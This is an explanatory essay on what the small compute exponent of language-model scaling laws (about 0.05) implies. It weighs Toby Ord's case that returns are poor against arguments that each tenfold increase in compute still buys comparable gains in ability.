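# What small scaling-law exponents say about returns to AI training compute

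## What an exponent of 0.05 means in numbers

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text, and training it with more computation dependably improves it. In 2020, a group at OpenAI found that the improvement follows a simple curve, called a scaling law. A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives a model's prediction error from the amount of computation, the amount of text or the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) used in training. The law for computation has an exponent of about 0.05. People who accept this small number still disagree about whether it is bad news, largely because they mean different things by "returns".

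### Loss, compute and power laws

Training starts by splitting text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An English word averages about 1.4 tokens. The model reads a sequence of tokens and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. It repeats this at each position, billions of times.

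Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. It is the average, over text the model did not train on, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. The unit is the nat, and lower is better. A model that gave probability 1 to every correct token would have a loss of zero. A probability of one half each time gives 0.69 nats, and one in twenty gives 3.00. A model that gave equal probability to every token in a vocabulary of 50,257 (the size in the 2020 experiments) would have a loss of 10.8. When the probabilities vary from token to token, a loss of 3.00 means that the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the correct tokens is about one in twenty.

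Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the correction. Older papers use petaflop-days. A petaflop-day is 10^15 operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 operations. One pass of a model with 1.5 billion parameters over 23 billion tokens therefore takes about 2 × 10^20 operations, or 2.4 petaflop-days.

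A power law ties two quantities together by a fixed power. If loss is proportional to compute to the power minus a, then multiplying the compute by ten multiplies the loss by 10^-a, and it does so from any starting point. The number a is the exponent. On a chart with logarithmic scales on both axes the relation is a straight line with slope minus a, which is why scaling-law charts look so orderly. (A straight line on such a chart is no sign that progress is steady in the everyday sense. It is a sign that equal multiplications of one thing go with equal multiplications of the other.)

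### The compute law of 2020

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained a large family of Transformers, the network design behind nearly all current language models. The smallest had 768 parameters and the largest 1.5 billion, leaving out those that merely encode the vocabulary and word positions. The text was WebText2, a collection of 20.3 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to and that had earned at least three points of approval there, about 23 billion tokens in all. The researchers then asked what loss the best-sized model reached at each level of compute, and fitted

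L = (C_c / C)^0.050

where C is the compute and C_c is a constant, 3.1 × 10^8 petaflop-days. The constant is simply the compute at which the formula would give a loss of exactly 1 nat, and it has no deeper meaning, since it shifts with the way one cuts text into tokens. The exponent carries the interest. The relation held over eight orders of magnitude of compute, on two conditions: enough text to learn from, and a sensible division of the budget. In these experiments the best use of a tenfold increase was a model about five times larger that trained on about twice as much text, a recipe that later work revised towards more text.

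The curve held in its first big extrapolation. Later in 2020 OpenAI trained GPT-3, whose largest version had 175 billion parameters and used 300 billion training tokens (about 3,600 petaflop-days by the six-operations rule). *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports at most a slight departure from the power law over two further orders of magnitude of compute. With those runs available, *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) listed the exponent for language as 0.048. A much newer fit of the same simple form, in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), gave 0.044. So "about 0.05" is a fair summary of fits of this kind.

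With an exponent of 0.05, a tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10^-0.05, or 0.891, a reduction of 10.9%. Doubling the compute reduces the loss by 3.4%. To halve the loss, compute has to double 1/0.05 = 20 times, which is a factor of 2^20 = 1,048,576, or about six tenfold increases. The 2020 experiments span roughly one such halving, since the formula gives a loss of about 6 nats at a ten-millionth of a petaflop-day and about 3 nats at a tenth of one.

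The 11% and the million come from the same exponent, but the million is far more sensitive to the exponent's exact value. At 0.048, a tenfold increase in compute removes 10.5% of the loss; at 0.057, the value that Kaplan and colleagues got before they corrected for inefficient batch sizes, it removes 12.3%. That difference is small, but the compute needed to halve the loss falls from about 1.9 million times the starting amount to about 190,000 times. The million is therefore good only to within a factor of ten or so, because it is two raised to the reciprocal of the exponent, which magnifies small errors.

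The following example traces the curve from a loss of 3.00, which the formula predicts at about a tenth of a petaflop-day of training compute.

| Compute (petaflop-days) | Loss (nats) | Cut in loss (nats) | Share of loss removed | Cut per added petaflop-day | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.00 | | | | 5.0% |
| 1 | 2.67 | 0.33 | 10.9% | 0.36 | 6.9% |
| 10 | 2.38 | 0.29 | 10.9% | 0.032 | 9.2% |
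| 100 | 2.12 | 0.26 | 10.9% | 0.0029 | 12.0% |

Loss falls by the same 10.9% from each row to the next, so the absolute reduction shrinks as the loss gets smaller. A 10.9% reduction is 0.33 when the loss is 3.00, but 0.26 when it is 2.38. This follows from the arithmetic and doesn't reflect a change in the model.

The loss cannot keep falling to zero, because text is partly unpredictable. Several words could follow "my favourite colour is", and no model, however large, could reliably predict which one the writer chose. The irreducible loss, or floor, is the part of the loss that no model could remove. The reducible loss is the total loss minus that floor.

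Kaplan and colleagues knew that their formula has no term for a floor on the loss and must fail at some scale. Their results suggested this could happen at about 10,000 petaflop-days, where the compute law starts to predict a lower loss than their separate law for the amount of text allows, though they thought this figure could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. Even with the GPT-3 results, Henighan and colleagues could not get a meaningful estimate of the floor for language. Fits that do include a floor give a larger exponent for the part of the loss above it.

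### What "returns" can mean

In economics, "diminishing returns" means that each added unit of input brings a smaller gain. For a power law, that gain is the slope of the curve, which is proportional to compute to the power −(1 + a). *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) shows by differentiating the formula that the gain falls as compute grows for every positive a. In the table, it falls about elevenfold per row, from 0.36 nats per added petaflop-day to 0.032 and then to 0.0029.

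Falling returns per added unit of compute don't show that 0.05 is a poor exponent, because returns fall even faster when the exponent is larger. If the exponent were 1, doubling the compute would halve the loss, which nobody would call poor scaling. Yet the gain per added unit would fall a hundredfold with each tenfold increase in compute, compared with about elevenfold at 0.05, because most of the loss would already have been removed. Kaplan and colleagues wrote in their discussion that there are "diminishing returns with increasing scale" because the relations are power laws, and that reason would apply equally to an exponent of 1.

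The exponent determines how much more compute a given fractional improvement takes. Zhao and Ren give the compute multiplier for halving the reducible loss as 2^(1/a), where a is the exponent. The formula here has no floor, so the reducible loss is the whole loss. The multiplier is 2 at an exponent of 1, 4 at 0.5, and the million given earlier at 0.05. This difference is large, and the pessimists' case depends on it.

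People in AI more often think of the gain per tenfold increase in compute, a natural unit because the field's budgets and charts move in multiples. Whether that gain is steady depends on how it is measured. Across the four models in the table, the loss falls by shrinking amounts in nats (0.33, 0.29, 0.26), but each drop is the same share of the remaining loss. The typical probability of the right token rises by growing amounts (1.9 percentage points, then 2.3, then 2.7). If the formula kept holding, those increases would keep growing until the loss reached 1 nat, then shrink.

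Returns are log-linear when each equal multiplication of compute brings an equal gain on some scale. Any power law has log-linear returns if the scale is the logarithm of the loss, so finding such a scale is easy and proves very little. It is harder to show that the scale tracks something people want, and nats do not obviously do so. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) points out that the meaning of loss is information-theoretic and does not directly describe performance on any real task. The size of a fall in loss therefore does not show how much the fall matters, and a fall from 2.38 to 2.12 nats cannot be dismissed just because 0.26 is a small number.

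The gain per year also depends on how fast compute grows, which the curve doesn't show. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord quotes estimates from the research institute Epoch AI that training compute had been rising about fourfold a year, while better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by about a factor of three each year. Together, these give about twelvefold yearly growth in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the savings from better algorithms and data.

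As an illustration only, the 2020 law implies that fourfold annual growth in compute would reduce the loss by 6.7% per year, and twelvefold growth would reduce it by 11.7%. Halving the loss takes twenty doublings of compute, or about a million times as much. Fourfold growth is two doublings a year, so the halving would take ten years. At the twelvefold rate, it would take between five and six.

As long as compute keeps multiplying at a steady rate, a power law produces a steady percentage fall each year, however small the exponent. If raw compute stopped growing and only the algorithmic savings continued, the yearly fall would shrink to about 5%, even though the exponent and the gain from a tenfold increase in compute would stay the same. Progress can therefore be fast over time even when each unit of compute yields little, but someone has to pay for the additional compute.

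People read the exponent in three ways. Ord takes it as proof that returns to compute are extremely poor, because modest fractional gains in accuracy need enormous multiples of the resources, and *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents* (Succi, Coveney and Hansen, 2026) more recently argues the same. Others answer that each tenfold increase in compute still brings a comparable step in what models can do. Evidence for this includes a capability index compiled from many benchmarks, which, according to Fogelson and colleagues, rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. A third view is that the exponent settles neither claim, because it gives only the fall in loss, not what that fall is worth or what the next tenfold increase will cost.

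## The case that returns are extremely poor

Warnings about diminishing returns in deep learning are older than the current argument. Neil Thompson of MIT and three colleagues published *Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns* in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2021. Andrew Lohn's *Scaling AI*, a 2023 report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, gave a similar warning. In January 2025 Toby Ord went further and argued that the 2020 scaling law proves that returns are poor. That same law had convinced people such as Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, both then at OpenAI, that larger models were the way forward.

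### Ord's argument, step by step

Ord's Forethought essay opens with an OpenAI chart that plots the share of problems the o1 model solved on AIME, a mathematics contest for strong high-school students, against the compute used. The points rise in a straight line on a logarithmic compute axis, so each further ten percentage points requires multiplying compute by the same factor. Steady gains in accuracy therefore require exponential growth in compute. Ord notes that in computer science, needing exponentially more resources for linear gains usually means that a problem is intractable, at least with the method in use.

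Ord thinks the 2020 charts by Kaplan and colleagues, which have logarithmic scales on both axes, also mislead by hiding the slope. Each axis covers only the range of the data, so each line runs from one corner of the chart to the opposite corner, as it would for any power law, steep or shallow. The axis labels show how shallow the slope is, because compute covers about eight powers of ten while loss covers about half of one. With equal scales, the line would drop one unit for every twenty it moved to the right.

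To make so shallow a slope easier to grasp, Ord defines accuracy as the reciprocal of the loss. The algebra is short:

L ∝ C^−0.05, so 1/L ∝ C^0.05, so C ∝ (1/L)^20

Accuracy in this sense grows as the 20th root of compute, so the compute required grows as the 20th power of accuracy. A 10% gain in accuracy takes 1.1^20, or 6.7, times as much compute, and doubling accuracy takes about a million times as much. Likewise, the amount of text required grows as the 11th power of accuracy, and the number of parameters as the 13th.

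This claim differs from the one about o1. A 20th power is polynomial growth, which is slower in the long run than exponential growth, and computer scientists often use the boundary between the two to separate tractable problems from intractable ones. Ord answers that the polynomials they have in mind rarely go above the third power. He adds that the later Chinchilla scaling law, from a 2022 DeepMind study, implies even poorer returns, but that depends on how one treats the floor under the loss.

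Ord also points to GPT-3 and GPT-4, which each took roughly 70 times as much compute to train as the model before. GPT-2 took about 4 × 10^21 operations, GPT-3 about 3 × 10^23 and GPT-4 about 2 × 10^25. He writes that in any other part of life, people would hope for a visible improvement from 70 times the resources, and would normally take a continuing need for such increases as proof that an approach was failing to scale.

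In his view, returns remain poor even with better algorithms, which reduce the compute needed for a given result but don't change the shape of the curve. Similarly, a computer scientist would get little credit for repeatedly reducing the constant factor in an exponential-time algorithm.

### Which steps follow from the exponent

The algebra is correct, and nobody in this debate disputes it. But Ord's conclusion also depends on the premise that halving the loss is a sensible unit of improvement.

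That premise does a lot of work. Suppose that one measured accuracy by the typical probability a model gives to the right token, instead of by 1/L. Under the same 2020 law, starting from a loss of 3.00 nats, doubling that probability from 5% to 10% takes about 190 times the compute. Doubling 1/L takes a million times. The models and the law are identical in both cases, and only the definition of accuracy has changed. (Nothing makes the probability the right measure either. Which scale tracks anything useful is a separate problem.)

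The estimate that halving the loss takes a million times more compute is less reliable for future halvings than for past ones. The 2020 experiments covered a single halving, from 6 nats to 3. A second would bring the loss to 1.5 nats, but later fits estimate that the loss on their own text can't fall below about 1.7. The two figures are only roughly comparable because the text and tokens differ. If the floor is anywhere near 1.7, though, no amount of compute would achieve the second halving.

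The comparison with intractable problems is the weakest step in Ord's argument, but most of his point holds without it. Complexity theory describes how the work of solving a problem completely grows with the problem's size, such as the number of cities on a delivery route. Ord's curve describes how the work grows with the quality of an approximate answer. Succi and colleagues make a fairer comparison, with numerical methods, where scientists use more computation to get a smaller error. Most methods that divide space into a grid have an exponent of about 2, so halving the error takes about 1.4 times the resources. Monte Carlo methods, which rely on random sampling, have an exponent of about one half, so halving the error takes four times the resources, which practitioners already regard as poor. Even with an exponent of 0.1, the top of the range that Succi and colleagues quote for language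 models, halving the error takes 1,024 times the resources.

Critics had objected that a numerical method should drive its error to zero, whereas nobody expects this of a language model. Succi and colleagues grant this for the sake of argument but reply that what matters is efficiency, or how fast the error falls as resources grow. They explain the small exponents with a theory by Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan, in which the exponent is about 4/d, where d is the number of independent directions in which the data really vary. Succi and colleagues put d near 100 for language models, which gives an exponent of about 0.04. If this is right, the small exponent reflects the complexity of the data, and better engineering may not change it much.

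They conclude that any data with d above 40 must give an exponent below 0.1 and are therefore "doomed to unsustainability". But they describe 4/d as a lower bound on the exponent, so the actual exponent could be higher than 0.1. Showing that training is unsustainable would also require a price for energy and a value for the result, and the derivation includes neither.

Ord's point about algorithms is right about the exponent, but it is misleading about progress because savings that recur every year keep lowering the loss, just as growing compute does. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) argues on this basis that continued progress depends jointly on the exponent and on how quickly hardware, algorithms and systems can deliver further doublings in efficiency. It also notes that these doublings have no agreed pace comparable to Moore's law, the historical pattern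 in which the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, so Ord could reasonably ask what happens when they slow down.

### What Ord concedes

Ord called his essay a paradox because he accepts that scaling has worked. In the Forethought essay, he writes that progress over time has been impressive and that much of it is due to scale. He considers quadrupling the size of training runs every year a remarkable feat of logistics, though he would count it as a cost. But he denies that the scaling laws show efficient scaling, and calls them "a proof of poor but predictable scaling".

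He thinks Sutskever and Amodei were nonetheless impressed because compute still had a lot of room to grow. A run thousands of times larger than any earlier experiment was within reach of a big company, and scaling up might produce a system that could replace more than half of all human labour. Such a system could be worth its price even if performance improved very slowly with compute.

Ord's largest concession is that financial returns might rise very quickly with the technical measures of quality, perhaps faster than in proportion to compute. He also allows that scaled-up systems might become good enough to improve themselves. These concessions limit the claim that returns are extremely poor to loss and similar scores per unit of compute. Someone who accepted that claim could still think the next tenfold increase in compute was well worth the money.

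In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, he repeated the factor of a million. He said that most people, if asked in advance how much compute it should take to halve the error, would have hoped for far less. But he also said that it isn't clear the error score matters fundamentally, and that it may be a bad measure. Users felt a large improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and again from GPT-3 to GPT-4, though the loss hardly moved for "a mere 70-fold increase" in compute. He said that capability as people experience it had scaled "really quite well" with compute.

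Under the 2020 law, a 70-fold increase in compute removes 19% of the loss, and two such increases remove 35%. So the loss fell by only about a third over the whole improvement from GPT-2, which could barely stay on topic, to GPT-4. This makes it hard to infer a model's value from its loss, whether to argue that returns are good or that they are poor. It also doesn't show that cutting the loss by another third would bring as much improvement.

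Ord cited GPT-4.5, which OpenAI trained with about ten times the compute of GPT-4, as evidence that the gains people felt had weakened. He told 80,000 Hours that press reports described disappointment inside the company, and that OpenAI announced the model's retirement soon after its launch. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also says that OpenAI dropped GPT-4.5 even though it improved in line with the scaling laws, which suggests that these laws predict technical measures but not necessarily economic value.

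One withdrawn product is weak evidence, though, since a model can be better than its predecessor and still cost too much to run. The comparison with GPT-4 is also uneven. On a logarithmic scale, a tenfold increase is a little over half of a 70-fold one, so even perfectly steady returns would give about half the usual improvement between generations.

### Later statements and direct replies

In February 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum opened a thread on Ord's series of essays about scaling, where he restated the view more broadly (Tremlett and Ord, *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, 2026). He wrote that all kinds of compute scaling are "quite inefficient on most standard metrics", including reinforcement learning (training by reward for success at tasks) and spending more compute each time a model answers. In his view, the gains are steady but come from exponentially growing inputs.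 That growth can't continue forever, and it may be hiding basic defects in the learning algorithms.

He also distinguished between the scaling law, which is a formula for loss, and the practice of adding chips to get more useful systems, though people often treat them as the same thing. He was neutral on whether the formula would keep holding, but thought the practice was becoming less effective for training on text, which could happen even if the formula held perfectly. This version of the case rests less on the exponent than on costs, the supply of text and what has happened to recent models. He did not rule out new ways of scaling that would replace the old ones, and he expected compute's contribution to AI progress to fall by about half.

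Ben West replied in the thread by pointing to an OpenAI post with charts showing the company's compute and revenue each roughly tripling every year. As he understood it, OpenAI's argument was that costs rise exponentially but value does too, so the spending is still worthwhile. West added that the usual way of valuing longer tasks is too crude. If a model that can do a task twice as long is worth exactly twice as much, then doubling task length could never justify more than doubling compute. He found this implausible and asked whether anyone had evidence on how value changes with capability.

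Ord doubted that the trend in OpenAI's first chart caused the trend in the second. He wrote that the slope for loss is about −0.05, but for revenue to triple with each tripling of compute, the exponent would have to be almost exactly 1 and stay there while the industry changed its training methods. He thought it more likely that revenue was paying for the compute.

Ord is right that two series growing at the same rate for a few years can't show which one drives the other, and he gives good reasons not to expect revenue to follow a simple law, such as competition and the supply of new customers. His appeal to −0.05 is weaker, because an exponent for loss puts no limit on an exponent for revenue, and his own essay had said that revenue might scale much better than loss. Ord didn't directly answer West's question about evidence, because neither of them had data on value.

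In *All of Toby_Ord's Comments + Replies*, a page of his forum posts, Ord drew a milder conclusion than his essay's title suggests: the end of easy scaling "lengthens timelines somewhat" and makes money and raw compute less of an overwhelming advantage. David Manheim replied that training on text might well have further to go, and that synthetic data (text that models themselves produce) and reinforcement learning both had room left. He added that poor returns stop mattering if little more improvement is needed to reach very capable systems. A scaling exponent can't show how much more is needed, since it only measures how much compute each improvement takes.

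Another forum user had compared scaling laws to Wright's law, under which the cost of making a product falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. Ord found the comparison useful and noted that both are power laws. But it is slightly awkward for his argument, because Wright's law also requires ever larger increases in output for each further saving, and industries have found this acceptable as long as demand kept growing.

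### Why a fixed budget might catch up

Diminishing returns have a second possible consequence, which concerns rivals more than progress. If more compute buys less and less, a company that outspends everyone may end up with little to show for it. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, turned this idea into a small mathematical model. (Thompson is the same Neil Thompson who gave the warning of 2021.)

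They start from a Chinchilla-style law with a floor:

L = 1070 C^−0.155 + 1.7

Here C is training compute in operations and 1.7 nats is the irreducible loss. The exponent of 0.155 applies only to the reducible part of the loss, so it isn't directly comparable with 0.05. Each tenfold increase in compute removes 30% of the reducible loss.

Two developers each start with $1,000, which buys 10^20 operations at about 10^17 operations per dollar. The "meek" developer never spends more than that. Hardware improves by a factor of 1.4 a year and algorithms by a factor of 2.8, so the same $1,000 buys 3.9 times as much effective compute each year as it did the year before. The other developer benefits from the same improvements and also multiplies its spending by 3.57 a year, so its effective compute grows 14-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues get the 3.57 figure by dividing the fivefold yearly growth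 of the largest training runs between 2010 and 2022 by the 1.4 that came from hardware.

The floor is the same for both and cancels out when one subtracts one loss from the other. What remains is the difference between two shrinking terms:

Gap = A(3.9^t C₀)^−α − A(14^t C₀)^−α

where A is 1070, α is 0.155, C₀ is the starting compute and t is the time in years. At the start the terms are equal and the gap is zero. The big spender's term shrinks faster, so a gap opens. Later its term is close to zero and has little left to lose, while the fixed budget's term goes on falling, and the gap closes. Working through the formula with their numbers gives the following.

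| Years | Spending, as a multiple of the fixed budget | Reducible loss, fixed budget (nats) | Reducible loss, big spender (nats) | Gap (nats) | Ratio of the two losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 3.6 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.12 | 1.2 |
| 3.3 | 70 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 340,000 | 0.10 | 0.014 | 0.088 | 7.2 |
| 20 | 110 billion | 0.012 | 0.0002 | 0.012 | 52 |

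The gap is widest after 3.3 years. To find that moment, Gundlach and colleagues set the derivative of the gap to zero, which gives

t = ln[ln(14) / ln(3.9)] / (α ln 3.57)

They count from the year when the fixed budget was enough to train one of the best models in the world, which they put at 2017 for $1,000. For a budget of $25,000 to $50,000, which is what GPT-2 cost in 2019, they place the widest gap in the early to middle 2020s.

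The exponent is in the denominator of the formula for when the peak occurs, so a smaller exponent means a later peak. The constant 1070 and the starting budget don't appear in the formula. With an exponent of 0.057, one of the values from 2020, the peak comes after about nine years (the paper gives "about 10"). With these growth rates, the height of the peak is always 24% of the initial reducible loss, whatever the exponent.

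So the gap would close at any positive exponent, because both developers are approaching the same floor. A small exponent only delays this. The paper's conclusion is often grouped with Ord's, but it depends on the shared floor, and the small exponent weakens it.

The last row of the table also requires spending about $110 trillion on a single training run, roughly the world's annual output. This weakens the argument only slightly, because the gap changed little when Gundlach and colleagues let investment slow down or stop growing after five years.

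### Does a small gap in loss mean a small gap in ability?

The equation shows how the difference in loss changes over time. Concluding from this that there is "little advantage in capabilities" requires assuming that the advantage depends on the difference in nats. After ten years, that difference has fallen to less than half its peak, but the last column of the table shows that the fixed-budget model has seven times as much reducible loss as the other model, up from about twice as much at the peak. If mistakes on a task were proportional to reducible loss, the bigger spender's lead, measured as a ratio of mistakes, would keep growing.

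Gundlach and colleagues recognize that loss is only a stand-in for ability, and they offer two ways to relate them. The first uses MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many academic and professional subjects. They fitted an S-shaped curve to existing models' scores as a function of loss, then used it to predict scores for their two hypothetical developers. The difference in scores starts small, becomes large and then disappears. For tasks that need two or five correct answers in a row, they raised the score to the second or fifth power, and the developer that spent more kept its advantage for longer.

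The shape of that result comes partly from the method. They calculated each model's loss, the quantity on the horizontal axis, from its size and training data using the Chinchilla law, rather than measuring it. The score also has a ceiling, so the scores of any two models that keep improving must eventually converge. Their ceiling is 80% because no model in their data had scored higher, and they note that a higher ceiling would change the relative heights of the curves.

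The paper's other measure is how much text an ideal observer would need to tell which of the two models predicts it better, with a 5% chance of error. This is about 2.65 divided by the gap in nats. As the gap shrinks the observer needs more text, and the paper describes the models as increasingly indistinguishable. But the observer needs only about 13 tokens when the gap is widest, about 30 after ten years, and about 220, a longish paragraph, after twenty years. An ordinary reader would do far worse than an ideal observer, but this is still a weak sense of "indistinguishable" for two models whose training budgets differ by a factor of 110 billion.

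Gundlach and colleagues found mixed support for their predictions in data from real models. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, models that cost between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens came much closer to the best models available. This fits a companion model in the paper, in which people with a fixed budget for running models catch up faster than people with a fixed budget for training them. When the researchers used the number of parameters as a rough proxy for training compute, the gap seemed constant or even growing, and they called the data inconclusive. For developers limited to models of 7 billion parameters, their equation predicts the widest gap around 2027, but the widest gap they observed came in 2023 and 2024.

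They also describe where the argument might fail altogether. It assumes that every model is learning to predict the same fixed body of human text, which contains a finite amount to learn. Reinforcement learning and synthetic data change what a model learns from, and they are uncertain whether their conclusion holds in those cases. A tiny difference in average loss can also hide a large difference in ability. For example, the few tokens that depend on arithmetic barely affect the average, but predicting them correctly requires the rules of arithmetic. In contests, where each side looks for situations the other has not mastered, a small edge might decide most games. In a 2026 follow-up, Fogelson and colleagues, a team that includes all three of them, narrowed the general claim. They say the gap must close on any measure with an upper limit, but on many measures without one, such as the length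 of task a model can complete, the bigger spender keeps its lead.

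## The case that each tenfold increase still buys a comparable gain

People who expect scaling to keep producing gains mostly accept the 2020 curve. They hold that each tenfold increase in compute improves ability by about as much as the one before, so returns are log-linear when measured in ability instead of loss.

### Who makes the claim

Kaplan and colleagues made a cautious version of this case in the paper that introduced the curve. In the same discussion that mentions diminishing returns, they warned that smooth changes in loss can hide large changes in what a model can do. They borrowed the phrase "more is different", the title of a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson, and compared the effect to economic growth, where total output can rise smoothly without showing which inventions are behind it. They left the idea for later work because they had measured only loss in their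 own experiments.

Five years later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in a blog post, *Three Observations*, that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it" (Altman, 2025). By resources he mainly meant training compute, data and the compute used to run the model. He thought developers could spend any amount of money and get continuous, predictable gains. He also wrote that the price of a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year. Because he thought the value of each equal step in intelligence grows faster than exponentially, he saw no reason for exponential growth in investment to stop soon.

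Altman's first observation implies, as Ord argues, that steady gains need exponentially growing resources. The two disagree about how valuable each gain is, and the exponent has no bearing on that. Altman supports his observation with scaling laws, but those laws predict loss, and intelligence has no agreed unit for checking that the gains are equal.

Dario Amodei, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, gave an example in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025) in which a model that costs $1 million to train solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model solves 40% and a $100 million model solves 60%. He wrote that another factor of ten may be the difference between an undergraduate's skill and a PhD's. The percentages are illustrative, and the pattern could not continue for long, because two more tenfold increases would bring the score to 100% at $10 billion. Amodei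 called such curves a crude average, because models have different strengths.

His essay also helps explain why the rising cost worries this camp less. Amodei guessed that better methods and hardware now multiply what a training budget buys by about 4 each year, compared with 1.68 in his team's 2020 estimate. At that rate, a developer with a constant budget would get a tenfold increase in effective compute about every 20 months. He added that companies usually put the savings into training smarter models and then spend more as well.

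In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI employee, built a forecast on tenfold steps in effective compute. His essay series *Situational Awareness* counted these steps between past generations of models and assumed that a similar number would bring another jump of similar size. Interconnects' *How scaling changes model behavior* criticizes this kind of forecast. It expects loss to keep falling and has few objections to the mathematics, but doubts that anyone can predict the practical effects of future models from a chart.

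Amodei extended the claim to reinforcement learning in a February 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel told him that nobody had published a scaling law for this kind of training. Amodei replied that other companies had reported scores on mathematics contests such as AIME that were log-linear in training time, and that Anthropic saw the same on a wide variety of tasks. He gave no figures for Anthropic's results, so outsiders can't check the broader claim. Ord reads the same kind of log-linear trend as a sign that the method scales badly.

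Patel also raised an objection, which he attributed to the computer scientist Rich Sutton, that a system that learned as people do wouldn't need billions of dollars' worth of data and compute to learn how to use Excel. Amodei agreed that this is a puzzle, since models train on trillions of tokens and no person ever sees that many words. He guessed that it doesn't matter, and compared training to something between human evolution and human learning. This may be a good answer to doubts that training will produce capable systems, but it doesn't address the complaint that training is inefficient.

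The broadest version of the claim has no formula. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026, described "a smooth, unyielding increase in AI's cognitive capabilities". Elsewhere in the essay, in a passage quoted by Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he said more carefully that the trend's continuation "is not certain" but has a decade-long record behind it. Glenn Lockwood, an engineer who writes about supercomputing, commented that the broad claim reinterprets scaling laws the way people have reinterpreted Moore's law so that it still holds. His criticism is fair, because a scaling law for loss gives a numerical prediction that an experiment can contradict, whereas a smooth increase in general capabilities has neither a unit nor a slope. Altman and Amodei also run companies that need investors to believe in the next step, so their word alone is weak evidence.

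### The argument in exact form

The argument is easier to assess as algebra. Write R for the reducible loss, C for compute and a for the exponent. The scaling law is then

R = A C^−a, so log R = log A − a log C

where A is a constant. Now suppose that ability, K, rises by a fixed amount s each time the reducible loss falls to a tenth of its value. Then

K = constant − s log₁₀ R = another constant + s a log₁₀ C

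Each tenfold increase in compute therefore adds s × a to ability. Neither s nor a depends on how much compute the developer has already used, so the next tenfold increase adds as much ability to the largest model as to the thousandth-largest. A smaller exponent makes each gain smaller, but the gains stay equal to one another. With an exponent of 0.05 instead of 0.10, each tenfold increase adds half as much ability, so a developer needs two of them to get the same gain.

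This is consistent with Ord's arithmetic, since the six or so tenfold increases that halve the loss are equal steps on this scale. Whether those steps are large also depends on s, which nobody can determine from a loss curve.

The conclusion assumes that the exponent stays constant and that ability tracks the logarithm of the reducible loss. If ability instead tracked the reducible loss itself, measured in nats, each tenfold increase in compute would bring a smaller gain than the last. The scaling law does not establish which relationship between ability and loss is correct.

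The formula's use of reducible loss instead of total loss also matters. Kaplan and colleagues illustrated the difference by imagining random tokens added to the text. No model can predict these, so they raise every model's loss by the same amount. Suppose they raised it by 10 nats. The tenfold increase that cuts the loss from 3.00 nats to 2.67, or by 11%, would then cut it from 13.00 to 12.67, or by only 2.5%, though the model would have learned just as much. Kaplan and colleagues suggested that distance from the noise floor would be a better measure of performance, and that even a small reduction in it might improve quality significantly.

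Small improvements can also add up over a long task. Interconnects gives the example of chip manufacturing, where a product has to survive hundreds or thousands of steps. If each of 1,000 steps succeeds 99.9% of the time, the whole sequence succeeds 36.8% of the time, but at 99.99% per step it succeeds 90% of the time. Similarly, when a language model has to get 1,000 tokens mostly right, an improvement that barely changes its average performance per token can make a task that looked impossible look solved.

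The extra reliability in this example would take far more than a tenfold increase in compute. Going from 99.9% to 99.99% means cutting errors tenfold. If errors fell in proportion to reducible loss, with the exponent of 0.155 that Gundlach and colleagues use, ten times the compute would raise the success rate from 37% to 50%. That is a useful gain, but reaching 90% would take nearly three million times the original compute. With an exponent of 0.05, the first tenfold increase would raise the success rate to only 41%.

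The calculation also assumes that errors are independent. A reader of the Interconnects essay asked whether a model with a 1% error rate makes random slips, fails on occasional hard steps, or repeatedly fails because it lacks a particular ability. In the last case, the model will fail whenever a task requires that ability, however reliable it is otherwise. Predicting how more compute would affect such errors requires an account of how models acquire abilities.

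### How a small fall in loss could hide many new skills

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, offer one. They conjecture that predicting text breaks down into separate skills and pieces of knowledge, each of which a model either has or lacks. They call these quanta, after Max Planck's discrete packets of energy. Some quanta help with far more predictions than others, and a well-trained model learns the commonest first. The last part of the conjecture is that their frequencies follow a power law, so the k-th commonest skill helps with a share of predictions

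p_k ∝ k^−(1+α)

where α is a positive number. In the simplest version, each prediction needs one skill, and a model that lacks the skill pays the same extra loss, Δ, every time. For a model that has learned the n commonest skills, the reducible loss comes from all the rest:

R = Δ (p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …) ∝ n^−α

The last step replaces the sum with an integral of k^−(1+α) from n to infinity, which equals n^−α/α. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, the number of skills is proportional to the number of parameters, N, so the reducible loss is proportional to N^−α. Smooth scaling then comes from many small jumps as the model learns one skill after another.

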